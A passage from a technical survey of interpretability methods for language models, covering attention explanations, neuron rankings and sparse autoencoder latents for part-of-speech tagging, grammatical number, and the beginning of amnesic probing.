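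Without such calibration, results vary widely. *ICE* (2026) reports how often attention-based explanations won a comparison in seven language models. When the test deleted words from film reviews, attention won 94.9% of the time in Qwen 2.5-7B but 44.0% in GPT-2. On news topics, GPT-2 had the higher rate, at 70.8% compared with 62.2% for Qwen. The rate also depended on the type of test. For Llama 3.2-3B, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, attention won 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with a second procedure, called retrieval. These differences fit Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to judge faithfulness case by case.

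The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that combining attention with gradients generally works better than using attention alone. But different methods of attributing an output to its input can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), so a low correlation between attention and gradients doesn't establish which of them is wrong.

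Researchers now have good grounds to treat an attention map as an accurate record of how one head weighted its incoming vectors, and as a source of hypotheses about the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes this position and requires ablation for any causal claim. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies a stricter test to GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and OPT. It first confirms that an intervention has redistributed 16–24% of the attention, then checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. An equivalent test for a head that seems to track nouns would move its attention from nouns to other words and check whether the model's predictions change where the noun matters. The control would move the same amount of attention between words of other categories.

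## Rankings of single neurons for tagging

Some dimensions of a hidden vector may matter more for tagging than others. Most studies of this question call each dimension a neuron. They use bar charts to show how many useful neurons each layer has, or print a sentence with each word coloured by the value of one neuron.

### Sorting neurons by a probe's weights

The usual ranking method comes from Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, who applied it to LSTM translation and language models. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, extended it to BERT, XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo:

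1. Join a word's hidden vectors from all layers end to end. For the 12-layer BERT this gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons, with the embeddings as layer 0.
2. Train one linear probe on the joined vector to predict the tag, with a penalty on large weights.
3. For each tag, sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights and take the few that hold a small share of the tag's total weight. Raise the share in steps, and rank the neurons in the order in which they first qualify for any tag.
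4. Train a new probe on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on, until its accuracy is within half a point of the full probe's.

The probe in step 2 minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid \mathbf{z}_i) + \lambda_1 \sum |\theta| + \lambda_2 \sum \theta^2$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the joined vector of word $i$, $t_i$ is its tag and $\theta$ stands for the probe's weights. The first penalty pushes many weights to zero. The second spreads weight over neurons that vary together, so that the probe doesn't keep one of them and drop the rest.

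For step 3, suppose three neurons have absolute weights of 6, 3 and 1 for nouns, and 1, 2 and 7 for verbs. At a share of 50%, the first neuron qualifies for nouns and the third for verbs. The second neuron qualifies only when the share rises above 60%, so it comes last.

Dalvi and colleagues checked the ranking in two ways. They set all but some of the neurons to zero in the trained probe, and they also trained new probes on the same selections. These are the results for English tags in a translation model with 2,000 neurons, where the full probe scored 93.5%:

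| Neurons kept | Others set to zero | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |

A new probe scores 87.2% using only the lowest-ranked fifth of the neurons, although they look useless in the first column. The ranking shows which neurons one probe relied on, and much of the same information is available in other neurons. Giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6% on this test, so even the top 20% of neurons do not beat a method that ignores context.

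Tagging nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen neurons each, while some closed categories needed fewer than ten. In a sentence coloured by activation, neuron 1902 was strongly positive for "Supports" and strongly negative for "misappropriated". The neuron distinguished present from past tense.

### Four hundred neurons out of ten thousand

Durrani and colleagues needed only a small part of each model to match the full probe on Penn Treebank tags:

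| Model | All neurons | Selected | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, selected | Selectivity, all | Selectivity, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9,984 | 400 | 96.04 | 95.86 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| XLNet | 9,984 | 400 | 96.13 | 96.49 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| Transformer ELMo | 7,168 | 430 | 96.39 | 96.07 | 22.7 | 37.3 |
| ELMo | 3,072 | 368 | 96.48 | 96.22 | 19.8 | 38.5 |

Selectivity rises because a probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorise words. With 250 neurons, BERT's accuracy drops to 93.70%. The most-frequent-tag baseline reaches about 92% on this kind of text, so the drop removes more than half of BERT's lead over it.

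The top neurons came from every layer in BERT and ELMo. In XLNet and the transformer version of ELMo, they came mostly from the lower layers, though none came from XLNet's embeddings. Tagging interjections and the word "to" took few neurons, while tagging plural proper nouns took many. Each tag used fewer neurons in XLNet than in the other models, but the total was about the same, so XLNet's neurons were shared less between tags.

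Durrani and colleagues argue that one probe over all layers distinguishes the layers more clearly than separate probes, whose accuracies are often almost equal. It does, but some of the differences it shows may be arbitrary. Residual connections carry each coordinate from layer to layer, so neuron 50 may have nearly the same value at layers 5 and 6, and small chance differences in training can determine which of the two gets the larger weight.

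The scale of a neuron's values also affects its ranking, as it does for layer weights. A neuron with small values needs a large weight to have much effect, and the penalties discourage large weights. Fayyaz and colleagues found that XLNet's embeddings have far smaller norms than its later vectors, which may partly explain why no embedding neurons made the list.

When the other neurons in BERT were zeroed, keeping the top 20% gave a tagging accuracy of 90.16%, and keeping the bottom 20% gave 16.86%. But Durrani and colleagues chose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ partly to make this gap as wide as possible, so its size is weak evidence for the ranking, and the new probes in the table are better evidence.

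### Selecting neurons with a probability model

A neuron's weight in a linear probe depends on which other neurons the probe can use, so one cannot judge a small set of neurons from a probe trained on all of them. Training a new probe for every candidate set would be fair but slow. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions one at a time would take roughly 38,400 probes for a single property.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid this with a probe that one can cut down without retraining. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past tense, they fit a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. For any set $C$ of neurons,

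$$p(v \mid \mathbf{h}_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_C;\, \mu_{v,C},\, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_C;\, \mu_{v',C},\, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

Dropping a neuron means deleting its entry from each mean and its row and column from each covariance matrix. Suppose a single neuron averages 0 for present tense and 2 for past tense, with a variance of 1 for both, and the tenses are equally common. A verb for which the neuron's value is 1.5 then has a 73% probability of being past tense. The method first picks the neuron that gives the correct labels the highest probability on held-out words, then adds the neuron that works best with the first, and so on.

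Torroba Hennigen and colleagues studied how the last layer of mBERT encodes features such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. These features are not POS tags, although Penn tags include some of them. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough to predict a feature, and adding more helped little. For fastText, whose word vectors ignore context, about ten were enough.

The Gaussian probe's weak point is its assumption that neuron values follow a bell curve. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that adding a neuron sometimes lowers the probe's estimate of the available information. The true amount can't fall, so the bell curve must describe some neurons' values badly.

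### Good probes with bad rankings

Both methods test a ranking with the kind of probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the ranking from the probe used to test it. They took hidden vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 of mBERT for nine languages and 13 properties, including part of speech. They tested each probe with its own ranking, the other probe's ranking, a random ranking, and reversed rankings that put the worst neurons first.

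They also added a ranking that uses no probe. It averages the hidden vectors for each value of the property and scores neuron $j$ by how far apart the averages are:

$$r_j = \sum_{v, v'} |q_j(v) - q_j(v')|$$

where $q_j(v)$ is the neuron's average over words with value $v$.

In nearly half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, every ranking did better than random and random did better than reversed, as one would hope. But in another group, which included most of the part-of-speech cases, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorising, because closed classes such as determiners and pronouns contain few distinct words and the Gaussian probe had the lower selectivity. High accuracy from 50 neurons is therefore poor evidence that a ranking has found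 the most relevant neurons.

With small sets of neurons, the linear probe scored higher using those chosen by the Gaussian method than those from its own ranking. Its own ranking matched the Gaussian one only as the sets grew.

Their second question was whether mBERT uses the neurons. Setting them to zero said little, since about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 could go without any effect on the output. So they shifted the neurons towards another value of the property instead:

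$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j \,\big(q_j(v') - q_j(v)\big)$$

with a larger multiple $\alpha_j$ for neurons higher in the ranking. The input words stayed visible, so mBERT would normally output the same words. A shift succeeded if it changed only the property, for example "makes" to "made". The table gives the success rate at layer 12, with the number of neurons at which it stopped improving in brackets.

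| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which did so well with small probes, is the worst in every row. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same, and that the ranking by averages is best at finding neurons that mBERT uses. The second conclusion is less secure, because the test favours that ranking. The ranking picks the neurons whose averages differ most, and the intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of that difference, so it moves those neurons the most. In XLM-R the linear ranking did about as well as the ranking by averages.

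None of the interventions changed a word's part of speech. Changing it while keeping the same dictionary word would be possible only for words like "fish", which can be a noun or a verb.

### Rotating the axes

All these rankings take the model's coordinates as given, although a rotation of them would make no difference to a purely linear model. If $R$ is the rotation and $W$ is the next matrix, then

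$$(W R^{\top})(R\,\mathbf{h}) = W \mathbf{h}$$

because $R^{\top} R$ is the identity. The same trick works for the weights of a linear probe.

In a made-up case with two neurons, the first is +1 for verbs and −1 for nouns, and the second is +1 for singular and −1 for plural. A 45-degree rotation turns $(a, b)$ into $(a - b,\; a + b)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Word | Original vector | Rotated vector | Probe's score, both versions |
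|---|---|---|---|
| eats (singular verb) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 |
| eat (plural verb) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | 1 |
| dog (singular noun) | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | −1 |
| dogs (plural noun) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | −1 |

The original probe has weights of 1 and 0, and the rotated one has weights of 0.71 and 0.71. They give identical scores, so both are 100% accurate. But a chart of the weights would show one part-of-speech neuron for the original probe and two equally weighted ones for the rotated probe. A heat map of the first rotated neuron would mark "eat" and "dog" as opposites and leave "eats" and "dogs" blank.

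The sum of squared weights is 1 in both versions, but the sum of absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41. The penalty on absolute weights in Durrani and colleagues' probe therefore favours directions that line up with the axes.

The number of neurons needed for tagging depends on the axes just as much. A linear probe for 44 tags computes only 44 weighted sums, so for any one layer there is a rotation after which 44 neurons hold everything the probe uses. Hewitt and Liang's probe with only ten directions scored 97.0% on ELMo's first layer, so ten neurons would be enough for that score after a suitable rotation. The 368 neurons that Durrani and colleagues needed for ELMo therefore reflect its axes as well as its grammar.

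### Why the axes are not arbitrary

Real transformers are not purely linear, and their coordinates are special to some degree. BERT's rescaling step multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, so the next step cannot simply undo a rotation.

Another reason is that most language models are trained with Adam, an algorithm that gives each parameter its own step size based on its recent gradients. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained a GPT-2 with 125 million parameters in rotated coordinates, and Adam did significantly worse. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that rotating the whole parameter space hurt Adam's performance in every setting tested.

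This means the choice of axes can affect training, but the axes need not line up with nouns and verbs. In a matrix-fitting experiment, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared training before and after rotating the axes. Plain gradient descent found the same solution up to rounding error. Adam's solution changed by about a third of its size, but the rotated runs recovered the target about as well on average.

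### Outlier dimensions

A few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, stand out in almost any plot because their values are enormous. In an extreme case, Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in a Qwen2.5 model. The Adam optimiser is a likely cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) links outliers to optimisers that, like Adam, keep running averages of the gradients. A variant of Adam that computes these averages in rotated coordinates almost eliminated the outliers.

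Outliers hide the differences between other neurons in a raw heat map. If one neuron has the value 40, the other 767 lie between −1 and 1, and the colours run from −40 to 40, those 767 neurons share 2.5% of the colour range and look identical, whatever the tag. Subtracting each neuron's average and dividing by its standard deviation before plotting fixes this, but it also makes noisy neurons as vivid as informative ones.

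Neurons with huge values can also distort a ranking. A probe needs only a tiny weight to use such a neuron, so sorting by weight ranks it too low. Sorting by the difference between averages may rank it too high, since a difference that is small relative to the neuron's own values can still be larger than the differences for other neurons.

An outlier dimension may be mistaken for a part-of-speech neuron. Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that the size of outlier dimensions correlates strongly with how often a token occurs in training. Determiners are far more common than most nouns, so such a neuron would separate the two without encoding any grammar. Comparing nouns and verbs of equal frequency would show whether a neuron tracks frequency rather than part of speech.

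### Neuron 221

Another way to interpret a neuron is to collect the examples that give it the highest values and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for whole sentences in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the last-layer vector of a marker that BERT places at the start of each sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

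The problem was general. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the study had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, as we would expect from the rotation argument if the axes had no special meaning.

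Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vector space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a topic. Annotators also differed widely in how readily they saw patterns.

Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. For 120 of the 768 neurons, sentences containing "can" became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four datasets as the neuron's value rose. The other words with many such neurons were also mostly function words, such as "that", "is" and "if". These are sentence vectors, so the result does not test part-of-speech neurons directly. But Dalvi and colleagues illustrated their English neurons with United Nations text, and a verb neuron found there should be checked again in novels.

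### Feed-forward neurons in Llama 3

The newest work on large models mostly studies neurons in the feed-forward networks, where single values are likely to be more meaningful. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) found such neurons for phrases and sentences in six models but did not study tags. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) looked for neurons that help Llama-3-8B produce a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as the next word.

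They estimated each neuron's contribution to the prediction by raising its value from zero to its actual level in ten steps and adding up the effects. In each layer, they kept the neurons that were most often among the top 5% for some category, then dropped those whose counts did not differ significantly between categories. This left 5,228 of 458,752 neurons, or 1.1%.

A classifier then predicted the category of the next word from which of the selected neurons were among the top contributors. Its accuracy averaged 73% in the first five layers and 92% in the last five. Always answering "noun" would score about 42%. The rise with depth is less informative than it looks because the contributions are to the word that Llama predicted, so the classifier's input already depends on the answer, most directly in the last layers.

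Switching the neurons off is a stronger test. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the next word changed category, compared with switching off the same number of random neurons.

| Original category | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| Verb | 46.3 | 4.5 |
| Adverb | 37.0 | 0.9 |
| Noun | 22.3 | 4.9 |

Llama clearly uses these neurons, but it is harder to tell whether it uses them for part of speech. Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected them for their influence on the output and compared them with random neurons, most of which have little influence. Damaging any influential neurons could change the next word and therefore its part of speech. The neurons that failed the significance test would make a better control, since they contributed just as regularly but didn't favour a particular part of speech.

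## Parts of speech in sparse autoencoder latents

Single neurons are hard to use for visualising parts of speech, because information about a tag is usually spread over many neurons and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now train new units to analyse instead of the model's own dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the hidden vectors of a frozen model. Its encoder turns each vector into a much longer code in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that code. Each number in the code is a latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version:

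$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden vector, $\mathbf{z}$ the code, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ the rebuilt vector and each $\mathbf{b}$ a learned offset. TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ and uses no part-of-speech labels.

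Suppose hidden vectors have two coordinates and the SAE has four latents, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder use the same directions, the offsets are zero and $K$ is 1. For the vector (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4, 5 and 1.4. TopK keeps only the 5, so the code is (0, 0, 5, 0), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Only one latent is active, although both coordinates of the vector are nonzero. If the third latent were active only on plural nouns, it would identify them much more cleanly than either coordinate.

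This hope is based on the superposition hypothesis, according to which models represent more properties than they have dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Only a few properties apply to any one token, so a sparse code might separate them. SAEs also avoid the rotation problem of neuron rankings, because rotating the hidden vectors and the SAE's directions together leaves the code unchanged.

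However, SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input accurately from few latents, and those latents need not be meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the TopK kind recovered 43%. The recovered directions were mainly the most common ones, which is less of a problem for parts of speech than for rare concepts.

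### One probe for each tag

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, give the most detailed account of how POS tags relate to latents. They took hidden vectors from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B (counting the embeddings as layer 0), close to the output, and encoded them with a public TopK-style SAE that turns 4,096 coordinates into 131,072 latents. The text came from GUM, an English treebank of about 252,000 tokens from many genres, labelled with the 17 universal POS tags.

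A linear probe for each tag predicted whether a word had that tag. As in the raw neuron rankings, a penalty pushed most weights to zero and the remaining weights determined the order, but here the latents were ranked only by positive weights. The noun probe still gave non-zero weights to 10,043 latents, and the coordinating conjunction probe gave them to 645. One latent dominated the determiner ranking with a weight of about 5.5, while the highest weight for adjectives was only 0.8.

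When a word had several tokens, the probe received the latents of the first token. Bondielli and colleagues chose that token because the word's identity first becomes available there, but in a left-to-right model such as Llama, the first token of "fishmongers" only partly identifies the word.

### Coverage and the 95% rule

To find out how many latents a tag needs, Bondielli and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the tag's tokens on which at least one of its top $k$ latents is active:

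$$\text{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|} \sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some latent } \ell \text{ in } L_c^{(k)} \text{ has } a_\ell(t) > 0\big]$$

where $T_c$ is the set of tokens with tag $c$, $L_c^{(k)}$ the tag's top $k$ latents and $a_\ell(t)$ the value of latent $\ell$ on token $t$. The tag's group is the smallest set of top latents that reaches 95%.

Suppose a text has 20 conjunctions. The top latent is active on 12 of them, the second adds six more and the third adds one. Coverage rises from 60% to 90% to 95%, so the group has three latents. A group can be larger than necessary, because a second latent active only on the same 12 words as the first would still have been included without adding any coverage. Conversely, a latent active on every word would reach 100% on its own, even though it doesn't mark any part of speech.

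The table shows the group sizes for 12 of the tags, calculated from percentages in the study's appendix, and each group's coverage on held-out text. The last column shows distinctiveness, which measures overlap between groups.

| Tag | Latents in group | Coverage on held-out text (%) | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCONJ | 4 | 97.6 | 0.26 |
| PUNCT | 7 | 94.9 | 0.33 |
| PART | 8 | 99.3 | 0.32 |
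| DET | 11 | 97.7 | 0.35 |
| ADP | 16 | 98.1 | 0.35 |
| AUX | 28 | 95.2 | 0.30 |
| NOUN | 34 | 94.9 | 0.34 |
| INTJ | 38 | 92.4 | 0.09 |
| VERB | 52 | 95.2 | 0.30 |
| PROPN | 60 | 97.3 | 0.27 |
| ADV | 72 | 96.0 | 0.22 |
| ADJ | 81 | 94.4 | 0.31 |

The closed classes need about 15 latents on average and the open classes about 56. These group sizes mostly follow the variety of word forms in each class, so Bondielli and colleagues advise against concluding that Llama has a crisp concept of "conjunction" and a vague one of "adjective". English has few conjunctions, and four latents could cover nearly all their uses without representing any general category, if one responded to "and", another to "or" and so on.

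The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier that chose among all 17 tags using only these latents tagged 87% of words correctly, close to its accuracy with the full code. When Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the 498 with random latents, accuracy fell to 69%, and when they replaced all of them, it fell to 24%. Random latents are a weak baseline, though, because most latents are rarely active. A comparison with random latents that are active as often as the original 498 would be fairer.

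Needing only a few hundred units for tagging is also not peculiar to SAEs, which makes the small number less remarkable. Durrani and colleagues found that 400 raw BERT neurons were enough for a tag set with finer distinctions, though the models and texts differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Reading the co-activation heat map

Bondielli and colleagues' main picture is a heat map with a row for each true tag and a column for each group of latents. A cell gives the share of held-out words with the row's tag on which at least one latent from the column's group is active. Here is a made-up version with three tags:

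| True tag | NOUN group | VERB group | ADJ group | Row total | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| VERB | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.59 |
| ADJ | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0.59 |

The diagonal shows coverage. The off-diagonal value of 0.75 means that three quarters of nouns activate at least one latent in the adjective group. It does not mean that a classifier mistakes 75% of nouns for adjectives, since a word can activate several groups at once and the classifier also uses how strongly each latent activates. The map is not symmetric, as only 55% of adjectives activate the noun group. Large groups have an advantage because one active latent is enough to count, whether the group has 81 latents or four.

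Distinctiveness is the diagonal cell divided by the row total:

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

where $M_{c,c'}$ is the cell in row $c$ and column $c'$. The mean over the 17 tags is 0.27. If every group were active equally often, it would be 1/17, or 0.06.

The score's formula adds up a row, so it measures how many other groups are active on a tag's words. Bondielli and colleagues say a score of 1 means that a tag's latents are active only on words with that tag, but testing this would require column totals. In the made-up table, adjectives score 0.59 even though their latents are active on most nouns. The row total is the average number of groups active on a word with the given tag. By this formula, nouns in GUM activate about 2.8 groups (0.949 / 0.336) and interjections about 10.

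Many of the overlaps make grammatical sense. Adjective latents are often active on nouns. Subordinating conjunctions overlap with prepositions, probably because words such as "after" and "since" can be either. Nouns overlap with verbs in pairs like "the drink" and "to drink". Interjections overlap with many tags, which Bondielli and colleagues attribute partly to annotators using INTJ for words as varied as "like", "well" and "God".

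Bondielli and colleagues also tested the groups on short invented sentences such as "There is a dog". Adding "loyal" before "dog" activated more adjective latents. On average, the group for a word's tag was active 94% of the time, but only 19% of the active groups matched the tag. Some of the mismatches came from the word's position. Several latents that were active on the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence activated on the "1" instead when the researchers put "1." in front, so these latents evidently responded to the first token and not to pronouns.

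### What the SAE adds to a probe

Three comparisons put the SAE results in context. Macro F1 is the average of the tags' F1 scores, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, random labels | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Hidden vectors, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The random labels are a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. From the gap of 34 points in accuracy, Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role. (Their text gives the real probe's macro F1 as 0.97 at this point, but the gap they report fits the 0.78 in their table.)

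This conclusion is hard to accept because the embedding probe, which has no context, does as well as the SAE probe. Real tags are easier to learn from word identity than random labels, because similar words, such as "can" and "could", tend to have similar embeddings and the same tag. A more direct test would be to measure accuracy separately for words that do not have their usual tag, as Kunz and Kuhlmann did for BERT.

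The SAE probe also makes more errors than the probe on the hidden vectors from which the SAE latents were computed (12% against 8%). Some loss is to be expected, since Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original vector. Bondielli and colleagues value SAEs for splitting the information into units that one can count and locate, and don't claim that SAEs make better taggers.

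It is less clear whether those units come from Llama or from the size of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with decoder directions fixed at random values. One of these SAEs detected concepts such as sentiment or news topic from a single latent with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as its fully trained counterpart. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Similarly, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on models with random weights can get surprisingly similar interpretability scores to those trained on real models. Repeating Bondielli and colleagues' count using an SAE with a fixed random decoder would show whether their figure of 498 reflects Llama's grammar.

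### Other layers

Bondielli and colleagues repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15 and describe the results as stable. The total number of latents hardly changes, but the groups do:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in all groups | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| NOUN | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| PROPN | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| ADP | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| SCONJ | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Mean distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

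At layer 2, nouns need far fewer latents than prepositions, while at layer 30 the reverse is true. The number of word forms is the same at every layer, so it cannot fully explain group size.

Latents that respond to several open classes may account for some of this. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied Gemma 2 2B latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In early layers, the activity of many of them was easier to predict from whether a word belonged to any of five classes (noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb) than from any single class. A latent like this would cover most nouns by itself but also be active on verbs, so the group would be small and have low distinctiveness. Nobody has checked whether Llama's layer 2 has such latents.

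Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that early latents in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B tend to recognise input tokens, while late ones promote particular output tokens. A latent that is active on determiners at layer 30 may therefore have more to do with the noun that is likely to come next than with the determiner itself, although it would help the probe in either case.

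Bondielli and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one model and one SAE, that their invented sentences cover few constructions, and that a probe's weights are not causal evidence that Llama uses the latents.

### SAE probes on 113 other tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE latents improve probes. They used 113 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a named athlete plays basketball, and took the last token's hidden vector from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they tried five kinds of ordinary probe and chose the best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly.

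SAE probes didn't help with scarce training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. They were also less robust to changes in the text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was inactive on the French translation. A latent that seems to mark a part of speech could also be tied to one language, and testing on GUM wouldn't show this because it contains only English.

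Even a perfect set of units might improve a probe only a little, so Kantamneni and colleagues do not reject SAEs on this evidence. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody specified in advance than to detecting known ones. Part of speech is a known concept with plenty of labelled data, so it is a hard case for showing an advantage. The first-token latents, which no tag set would have suggested, are closer to the unspecified concepts that Peng and colleagues describe.

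### Grammatical number

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) went further than either study by changing latents and measuring the effect on the next word. It mainly used Pythia-70m, a six-layer model, and examined singular and plural, which Penn tags mark, rather than whole parts of speech.

They used pairs of prompts such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", where the next verb should agree with "dog" or "dogs". They gave one latent the value it had in the other prompt and measured the model's preference $B$ for singular verbs, averaging over hundreds of verbs. The strength of the change from plural to singular is

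$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{changed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

If $B$ is −2 for the plural prompt, 2 for the singular one and 0 after the change, the strength is 0.5, so the latent accounts for half the difference. The table shows the strongest embedding latent in each of three models, on prompts with a relative clause like the one above.

| Model | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
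|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

All three latents have high values on plural nouns. Across the three models, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one embedding latent that had high values on singular nouns and affected the verb. They conclude that these models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. The SAE could also have produced some of this asymmetry. It must represent each vector with few latents, and it needs one fewer if the decoder's constant offset represents the more common value and a latent marks only the rarer one.

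Several of Pythia's plural latents also had narrower meanings. One activated most strongly for people and organisations ("farmers", "companies") and another for objects ("lamps", "trucks"). Others behaved almost identically, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAE had split a single property into several latents. Such splitting would also inflate counts like Bondielli and colleagues' 498.

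One latent near the end of Pythia strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov raised its value on the last token of these prompts. In unaltered prompts, however, its value depended on whether the noun inside the relative clause ("woman") was singular or plural, not on the number of the subject ("dogs"), so Pythia was not using it to make the verb agree with the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore counted a latent as part of the mechanism only if its values in unaltered prompts differed between singular and plural subjects.

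## Tests that remove part-of-speech information

Switching off one latent or neuron is a weak test of whether a model uses part of speech in general, because many latents and neurons carry information about each tag. Some researchers therefore try to delete everything in the hidden vectors that distinguishes the tags, then measure how well the model still predicts words.

### Amnesic probing

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg, who applied it to the 12-layer BERT:

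1. Take the last-layer hidden vectors of 100,000 tagged tokens and train a linear probe to predict the tags.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses, so that it can no longer tell the tags apart.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too. Repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always answering with the most common tag.
4. Pass the stripped vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and measure its accuracy.
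5. As a control, delete the same number of random directions from the original vectors instead.
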